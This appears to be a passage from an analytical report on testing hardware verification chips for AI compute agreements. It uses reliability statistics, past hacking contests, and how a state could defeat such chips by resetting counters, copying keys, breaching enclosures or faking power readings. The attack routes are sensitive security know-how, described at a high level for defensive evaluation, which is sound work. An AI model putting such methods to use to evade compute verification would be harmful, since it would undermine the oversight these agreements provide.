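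t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t)

A program that has run for 1,000 hours without a failure has an even chance of running for another 1,000 without one. Civil aircraft systems are supposed to suffer fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. An observer who relied on testing alone would need to see a billion hours without a failure to have even odds of a billion more.

The same reasoning applies roughly to attacks, if hours spent attacking replace running time. A processor that survived 13,000 hours of attack would have a 50% chance of surviving another 13,000 hours of attack by similar people using similar methods, and about a 9% chance of surviving another 130,000.

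Other evidence, such as a company's record with earlier products, helps less than one might expect. If the last *n* products all met their targets, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance that the next one will too at (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2), again for someone who starts with no other information. After five successes, the chance is 86%. This estimate also requires the products to be similar, and nobody has a good measure of how similar two complex designs are.

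Littlewood and Strigini returned to the subject in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011). They wrote that faster computers had made much longer tests practical on emulated systems, but that this exposed another limit, whether the test equipment can be trusted to recognise every failure.

#### Finding and fixing flaws

Repairing flaws as they turn up makes a system more reliable, but progress soon slows. Littlewood and Strigini report that between the 40th and 130th failures of a military-style command and control system, the estimated average time to the next failure rose 3.6-fold, while the total testing time rose almost twelvefold.

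In *Murphy's law, the fitness of evolving species*, Brady, Anderson and Ball model the chance that a flaw remains undiscovered. If testing triggers a particular flaw at an average rate of *r* times per hour, that chance after *t* hours is e^(−rt). The danger would shrink very quickly if a system had only one flaw, but a large system has many, and their rates differ enormously.

After 1,000 hours of testing, testers have almost certainly found any flaw that shows up every 10 hours. A flaw that shows up every million hours is probably still there but adds little to the failure rate. Most of the remaining failures come from flaws that show up about once in 1,000 hours, or once in 10,000 hours if testing has run that long. Brady and colleagues add up the failure rates from all the flaws and find that the total after *t* hours is about k/t, where *k* depends on the initial quality of the system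 and the range of conditions tested.

Making the system ten times as reliable therefore takes about ten times as much testing in total. Each tenfold increase in testing removes only about as many flaws as the one before. A team can go from 100 hours of testing to 1,000 in a few months, but going from 100,000 to a million may be impossible.

Brady and colleagues also prove that testing removes the smallest number of flaws consistent with the tests the system has passed. Flaws outside the area under test remain. This fits the common experience that a program that seems reliable to one tester soon fails for a second. It also fits what happened to the repaired RP2350, which failed when Ledger Donjon attacked a part that the second challenge had not covered.

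A repair can introduce a new flaw. Littlewood and Strigini point out that testing can give confidence in a repair only if the repaired system runs for a long time without failing. FETT's attackers checked the patches they received, but patches that arrived near the end of the event could be tested only briefly.

### Why the attacker has the advantage

An attacker needs only one flaw that the defender has missed, so the defender has to find every flaw an attacker might. Anderson's *Why Information Security is Hard* illustrates this with a large product that has a million flaws, each of which takes an average of a billion hours of testing to find. With so many flaws, a tester finds one about every 1,000 hours. In this example, the attacker tests for 1,000 hours a year and the defender for ten million.

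After a year the attacker has found one flaw. Anderson writes that the defender has found 100,000, and so has a 10% chance of having found the attacker's. The stated rates give 10,000 flaws and a 1% chance, which makes the argument stronger. Despite doing 10,000 times as much work, the defender will almost certainly have missed the attacker's flaw.

The example assumes that all flaws are equally hard to find and that people search at random. In practice, both sides look first where flaws are most common, so the defender is more likely to find the attacker's flaw than the example suggests.

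Anderson's *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* uses a model based on the k/t rule to show that making flaws easier to find helps attackers and defenders equally in the long run, because defenders also remove flaws faster. This equality no longer holds once a chip is on sale, because its designers can no longer remove flaws from its circuits, while attackers still benefit from better search tools.

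### Designs with few flaws

The argument depends on there being a large number of flaws. Anderson considers three ways to avoid its conclusion. The first is that perhaps only 1% of flaws affect security. That would multiply the attacker's work by 100, but in the example the attacker would still need only 100,000 hours a year, a hundredth of the defender's total.

The second approach is to remove many flaws with one change. If half the dangerous flaws are buffer overflows, a new compiler might eliminate them all. The SSITH processors apply this idea in hardware, so counting the flaws people found by hand would miss most of the benefit of a design like CHERI.

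The third is to make the critical part of the system small enough that the defender can find every flaw. Suppose a small hardware anchor has five flaws, each of which takes 1,000 hours to find on average. After 10,000 hours of testing, the chance that any remain is about 0.02%. If each flaw instead takes a million hours, the defender will probably miss all five, but an attacker will need about 200,000 hours to find the first. Anderson doubted that software companies would keep the critical part small, because doing so makes applications harder to develop. The maker of a chip that only has to measure and sign a few facts has less reason to add features.

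In *The worst truism in information security*, Gaynor objects to the saying that attackers need one flaw while defenders must be perfect. Gaynor argues that this saying treats finding and preventing flaws as a security team's only job and makes anything short of perfection seem worthless. Gaynor also warns that a team prepared for amateurs will do badly against a military intelligence service. Imperfect defences can still be worth having, but their value depends on the attacker.

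#### Evidence that there is nothing to find

Long testing can show that failures are rare, but a mathematical proof can support the claim that a design has no flaws of a certain kind. Littlewood and Strigini call this evidence for a "probability of perfection". Such evidence has an important advantage against a patient attacker, who can keep trying until a rare failure occurs.

In an invented example, a proof and a careful review give an inspector 80% confidence that a small circuit has no flaw that software can exploit. An attack exercise has a 50% chance of finding such a flaw if one exists. If the exercise finds nothing, the inspector's confidence rises to 0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5), or about 89%. A circuit that really is free of such flaws will withstand software attacks however long they last. If the only evidence is a clean test, confidence that the circuit will withstand attack falls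 steadily as the attacker's hours increase.

Justifying the 80% is the hard part. People make mistakes in proofs, and the software that checks proofs can also be wrong. In 1993 Littlewood and Strigini thought that proofs might one day give almost complete assurance for small, well-understood problems, but that no such problem yet existed. By 2011 the tools had improved, but they complained that nobody was recording how often a "proved" property turned out to be false. Without that record, an inspector has little basis for choosing 80% over 60% or 95%.

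A proof also applies only to a description of the chip, so a proof about the RP2350's source code would not have covered Cullen's attack on its power supply.

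## How these exercises compare with a state trying to defeat AI verification chips

An AI verification chip would have to report accurately on the computations it runs for years, while its owner is suspected of cheating. No state appears to rely on such a chip yet, so a comparison with FETT, Hack@DAC and the RP2350 challenge has to start from written proposals for one.

### What the proposals would require of hardware

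*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) sets out the most detailed design, known as FlexHEG. A small "guarantee processor" beside the AI chip monitors the data passing in and out, checks the work against agreed rules and signs a statement of the result. A secure enclosure around both chips either keeps a visible trace of any tampering or reacts to it, for example by erasing the signing key or destroying the AI chip with a voltage surge.

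An inspector might want to know how many calculations went into training a model. In this design, each guarantee processor counts the calculations on its own AI chip. When it sends data to another chip, it attaches a list with a separate count for every chip that contributed. Suppose chip A does 2,000 calculations and sends the result to chip B, which does 1,000 more and sends its result back. A single running total would count A's work twice and reach 5,000. Separate counts give the correct total of 3,000.

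An owner who could reset one of these counters could make a large training run look small. Other chips that received data from the altered one would presumably pass on the false figure. The owner could also cheat without touching the hardware, by stopping a run at the limit and entering its results as outside data in a supposedly new run. Petrie and Aarne suggest that auditors approve outside data or that the system hold it back for months. If the limit were 10²⁶ calculations and each restart meant a three-month wait, the owner would need about two and a half years to reach 10²⁷.

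Petrie and Aarne estimate that chips with built-in FlexHEG hardware would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older ones in advanced AI development. Earlier versions would use add-on parts or new firmware, so they would depend partly on the protections in existing chips.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) describes six ways to check compliance, one of which is security features in AI chips. Two others use separate devices to record network traffic or physical measurements such as power use, and three depend on whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence agencies. Features inside the chip give the clearest view of its work but are the hardest to secure, because the same chip has to run AI quickly and record its own activity. Replacing four million chips because of a flaw in their circuits would cost $120 billion at $30,000 each.

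#### Chip location

Export law may bring a simpler kind of verification into use sooner. The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would require a way to check whether exported AI chips have ended up in forbidden countries. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists the options as inspections, company attestations and location signals from the chips. In mid-November the Act was one of three chip-security bills being considered for the Senate's annual defence bill.

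Rehman (2026) objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the version of the bill a House committee passed in March mentions "periodic" audits, which an owner could prepare for, but does not require random ones. The bill's final text was due in December.

The semiconductor industry's US trade association has called the bill's tracking rules untested and possibly infeasible. But Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, says Nvidia told him privately that it could meet them (Bot Mutiny, *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking*, 2026). Nvidia has not confirmed this.

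Servers at known places can check a chip's location by sending it a message and timing the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply within five milliseconds means that the chip is at most 500 kilometres away. The owner can delay the reply but cannot speed up the signal. However, an owner who had copied the chip's key could use an ordinary computer near the server to answer in the chip's place. Longview Philanthropy's *New funding round on hardware-enabled mechanisms (HEMs)*, a call for research proposals, notes that an early prototype still needs to be tested against key extraction.

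*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) presents export checks as a chance to test mechanisms that a later AI agreement could use.

### Plans for attacking the designs

Ansari notes that RAND, a US research institute, wrote in 2024 that such mechanisms needed more research before they could stay secure in an adversary's possession. The following year, Baker and colleagues, most of them at RAND, proposed that developers first build the designs and try them in pilot projects. World-class attackers would then try to break them, perhaps in an international contest run by NIST or inside intelligence agencies, before manufacture began. This order would save the best attackers' scarce time for designs that are ready. Academics told Baker and colleagues that hardware companies rarely ask leading security laboratories to attack their products.

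Petrie and Aarne outline a development project costing $10 million to $100 million. They want red teams to test the enclosure, the guarantee processor and the software checks by attacking them, and then to do the same with the complete system. They estimate the labour needed to build each part but give no separate budget or schedule for the attacks.

Longview offered $2 million to $10 million in 2025 for research on these mechanisms, with adversarial testing as one of several topics. Its ideal applicant would attack the hardware directly and run several competitions over time, with well-resourced experts among the contestants. Longview also wanted contests in which some teams build devices that limit how much data can leave a machine and others try to defeat those devices. Baker and colleagues mention a further $4.1 million in grants for FlexHEG research in 2024.

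No public bounty or contest appears to have targeted a dedicated AI verification chip as of December 2026. Lucid Computing, which develops tools for checking where AI chips are and how much power they use, is setting up attacks on modified AI servers. Its *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* cites a progress review by Amodo, an engineering firm. The review found that red-teaming had not started for recomputation, in which an inspector reruns part of a declared job to see whether the results match.

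*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describes a system that outsiders could add to existing AI hardware. Its designers want critics to look for weaknesses in the written design before anyone attacks the equipment in a laboratory.

### What a state could bring to the attack

*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) assumes a "covert adversary", which exploits any gap in the checks and complies only where inspectors would probably catch it. A 2024 report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, placed this type between minimal adversaries, such as typical companies, which don't look for ways to cheat, and overt adversaries, which cheat with little concern about getting caught. Longview, which summarises the report, thinks nobody can reliably stop overt adversaries from tampering and sees covert ones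 as the best case for technical defences.

Petrie and Aarne think a covert adversary, meaning a state that signs an agreement and secretly breaks it, could assign hundreds of specialists to defeating verification. They think a state that openly left the agreement could assign thousands to removing limits built into its chips. For comparison, they cite Volkswagen, where dozens of employees helped rig cars to pass emissions tests. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* assumes that a state might spend billions of dollars on defeating verification.

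The state would also own the chips it was attacking. If it had 10,000 chips worth $30,000 each, destroying 100 of them in experiments would cost $3 million, or 1% of the fleet's value.

A state might even help design the verification chips. Petrie and Aarne worry that it could steer the design towards an enclosure that a particular laser attack would defeat. Baker and colleagues consider cases in which the chip's designer, manufacturer, operator and user all work together against the inspector. Several security experts they interviewed said that this differed from their usual threat models.

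The need for secrecy does limit a state acting covertly. Every extra participant is a potential whistleblower, and inspectors may ask to see a chip that the state has destroyed. Someone with manufacturing experience told Baker and colleagues that many people at a chip factory would normally know about a change to an existing design.

### The three exercises beside a state attacker

The last column of the table combines these proposals with inferences about how a state would behave.

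| | FETT | Hack@DAC | RP2350 challenge | State defeating verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Research processors emulated on FPGAs | Source code of an altered SoC with planted flaws | Manufactured microcontroller costing about $1 | Manufactured AI chips and their enclosures |
| Access | Over the internet, no physical attacks | Source code and search tools, no chip | Chip in hand, published start-up code | Thousands of chips in hand, own laboratories, perhaps a role in the design |
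| Attackers | More than 580 vetted researchers | 54 teams in 2018; eight competing for first place in 2025 | Anyone with a chip | Hundreds of specialists in secret, thousands if openly |
| Reward | Cash for reporting a flaw | Points and recognition | $20,000 for each of four winners | Undetected cheating while the flaw stays secret |
| Time | Three months, about 22 hours each | About two months, then a 48-hour final | August to December 2024 | Years |

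Hack@DAC has the most relevant target in one respect, because contestants attack altered versions of OpenTitan, which Petrie and Aarne name as a possible starting point for the guarantee processor. But none of the three exercises included a secure enclosure. An enclosure around an AI chip has to let out as much as 1,200 watts of heat, so it may need openings for air or pipes for coolant, and an attacker could try to get in through them. Petrie and Aarne think states can probably defeat the best enclosures available today, though they find the cost per device hard to estimate. The exercises also did not test whether someone could disguise a forbidden AI job as a permitted one, which might work even on flawless hardware.

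The RP2350 challenge gave attackers the access closest to what a state would have. Few outsiders could afford to ruin AI chips at $30,000 each, so the organiser of a similar contest for AI chips would have to supply them. A FlexHEG guarantee processor would ideally be open source so that rival states could check it, which means that keeping the design secret would offer little defence.

FETT may have had more participants than a secret state project would, but they spent far less time on the work. If 300 specialists each worked 1,800 hours in a year, they would put in 540,000 hours, about 40 times FETT's total. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, a processor that had survived all of FETT's hours would have about a 2% chance of surviving another 540,000 hours. But a public contest can attract people an employer might overlook. FETT's most successful known participant had previously competed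 in DARPA events on managing radio frequencies and exploring underground spaces with robots, according to Synack.

The incentives are opposite. A contestant gains by reporting a flaw, whereas a state loses the use of it once inspectors know.

A state also has much more time than participants in these exercises. Petrie and Aarne cite an estimate that AI chips stay useful for the most advanced development for 2.7 to 3.9 years after the next generation appears. But inspectors could recheck old usage records with better software, so a state cheating covertly would have to expect its deception to withstand checks not yet invented.

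### Useful early evidence or false confidence

A public exercise can expose the cheapest attacks, perhaps early enough for the designers to change the circuits. If a contestant with $1,000 of equipment can make a chip sign a false statement, a state can too. Petrie and Aarne already cite the RP2350 challenge to explain how an attacker could make a chip accept unapproved firmware and why a guarantee processor needs protection against voltage attacks.

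Public access to a design can also lead to more testing. One expert told Baker and colleagues about a hardware security laboratory that does 90% of its red-team work on open-source systems, which are easier to study and whose makers tend to be more willing to make changes. Rival governments are unlikely to share their classified assessments of a chip, but they could all observe the same public contest.

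The main danger is that officials remember that a chip survived an exercise and forget the conditions. RISC-V International's *University of Michigan’s MORPHEUS technology emerges unscathed from bug bounty effort* (2021) reported that an "unhackable" chip had lived up to its name, but the attackers had only a web interface to work with. If a government took a similar result as proof that a verification chip was safe, it might install millions of them and reduce other checks. A state that knew of a flaw could then cheat with less risk than it could have without the chips.

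Public exercises are useful mainly for rejecting bad designs, because a successful attack shows that any stronger attacker could also succeed, while a failed attack is mostly evidence about weaker attackers. A design that survives should go on to harder tests. Organizers should publish the exercise's limits prominently to reduce the risk of false confidence, but that risk is a poor reason to skip an exercise that could find easily exploited flaws.

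### When detecting a break-in is enough

Supporters of verification chips argue that the chips do not have to be unbreakable. If an agreement relies on inspectors to notice violations, it may need only enclosures that show signs of tampering. Ansari compares this with the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which aims to ensure that an attack leaves evidence for inspectors to find later. Petrie and Aarne add that a system is secure enough if most states would lose more by cheating than they would gain.

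Their historical example, surprise inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention, is unconvincing evidence that such inspections make secret violations riskier. The treaty has no routine inspection system, and the Soviet Union ran a large secret weapons programme for years after joining it.

Tamper evidence works better the more chips the state has to open. Suppose the state owns 10,000 chips and inspectors examine 300 at random. They have about a 95% chance of picking at least one opened chip if the state has opened 100, but only a 3% chance if it has opened one. Both figures assume that inspectors always recognise an opened chip, but Petrie and Aarne mention that some Cold War seals can apparently be defeated.

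Tamper evidence should work well when a state has to alter many chips, but badly when one stolen key can sign for all of them, as it could in the attack on Intel's servers. So each verification chip should have its own key, and no chip the owner has should hold a key that can approve other chips.

Broken chips would complicate the inspectors' work, because a state could claim that a chip it had taken apart had failed. Petrie and Aarne report that one of Meta's training runs, on 16,000 Nvidia chips, was interrupted 466 times in 54 days, and that confirmed hardware problems caused most of the unexpected interruptions. Inspectors would therefore need to collect failed chips as well.

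The existing exercises provide little evidence about whether an inspector would detect an attack, because their organisers did not score detection. IOActive's attack on the original RP2350 destroyed the chip and Courdesses's required opening the package, so an inspector could probably have noticed either. Cullen and Muench attacked through the chip's power supply and may have left fewer traces, although an enclosure would have made the supply harder to reach.

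Inspectors also have to detect cheating quickly. Petrie and colleagues summarise a simple model of an agreement between rivals in an AI race. The agreement is stable if three conditions hold:

- cheating gives a state at most a 75% chance of winning the race
- the parties see at least a 10% chance of catastrophe without coordination
- they value winning at no more than about 1.5 times the existing balance of power

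With these figures, if the agreement is worth 1 and losing or catastrophe is worth 0, cheating is worth 0.75 × 0.9 × 1.5, or about 1.01, almost the same as the agreement. If inspectors could detect cheating soon enough to cut the chance of winning to 50%, the value of cheating would fall to about 0.68. In this model, even a chip that a state could eventually break would be useful if inspectors noticed before the state had a decisive lead.

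Other checks could compensate for chips with weak security. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes monitoring the link between a data centre's computers and the outside world. This avoids having to trust each chip but does not help find hidden data centres. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would require owners to switch off AI hardware if the available checks could not give enough assurance about its use. Inspectors or other approved means would then confirm that it stayed off.

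### A better-matched exercise

Lucid's testbed is the existing plan closest to a state attack on verification chips. The company is adding verification equipment to two servers, with 16 Nvidia H100 chips in total, at a government-funded research institute. The servers will continue to do ordinary work during the project. The equipment is supposed to verify where the chips are, how the institute uses them and which AI model they have loaded. The institute directs the attacks, which include faking attestation, falsifying power readings and physical tampering, and Lucid does not see the test plan in advance. Lucid will repair every flaw rated high or critical. The two sides will publish the results, including failures, under rules they agree on before testing starts.

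Lucid has allowed 18 months for the project and acknowledges that the resulting system will not be good enough for a treaty. One target is to estimate computing work from power use with an error of no more than 10%. A state that could exploit an error of that size across 100,000 chips could hide the work of 10,000. The plan does not mention planting flaws or recording the hours attackers spend.

A more demanding exercise could combine Lucid's plan with features of the earlier exercises. This combination is an inference from the sources, none of which proposes it as a whole.

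The exercise would start before manufacture, when designers can still change the circuits. An independent body would plant flaws in the chip's real source code, including some that resemble deliberate back doors, and keep the clean version secret so that reviewers could not find the flaws by comparing the two. The share of planted flaws that reviewers found would show how thorough the review was, and the designers would fix any flaws it found that were already in the code.

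Attackers would then receive manufactured chips in their enclosures, with enough spares to destroy some. They would have to make a chip sign a false statement, then return that chip in a condition that passes inspection. Inspectors would examine the returned chips and untouched ones without knowing which were which. This would measure how often attackers succeed and how often inspectors notice. Petrie and colleagues suggest taking sampled components apart to check that they match the design documents. The organisers could also test that procedure by including a few chips with a secretly altered layout.

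The organisers would pay attackers for their time as well as their results, and publish the hours, equipment and AI spending that went into both successful and failed attacks. They would also record when two teams independently found the same flaw, for use in capture-recapture estimates.

After each round, the designers would fix the chip, and both returning and new teams would attack the revised version. Raspberry Pi needed about six months to release a new version of a much simpler chip, so even one round a year would be ambitious.

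Each round would cost $5.4 million for twenty specialists working 1,800 hours each at $150 an hour, plus $6 million for 200 AI chips at $30,000 each. Three rounds would cost about $34 million. That is more than three times the maximum Longview offered across all its research topics, but far less than the billions a state might spend to defeat the chips.

Specialists from intelligence agencies would resemble the real adversary most closely, as Baker and colleagues' suggestion implies. But an agency that found a way to falsify a chip's reports might prefer to keep it secret for its own government to use. The organisers could reduce that temptation by inviting agencies from several rival states to attack the same design separately. If all the states were to use the same chip, an agency that hid a flaw would risk its own government being deceived by a rival that had also found the flaw.
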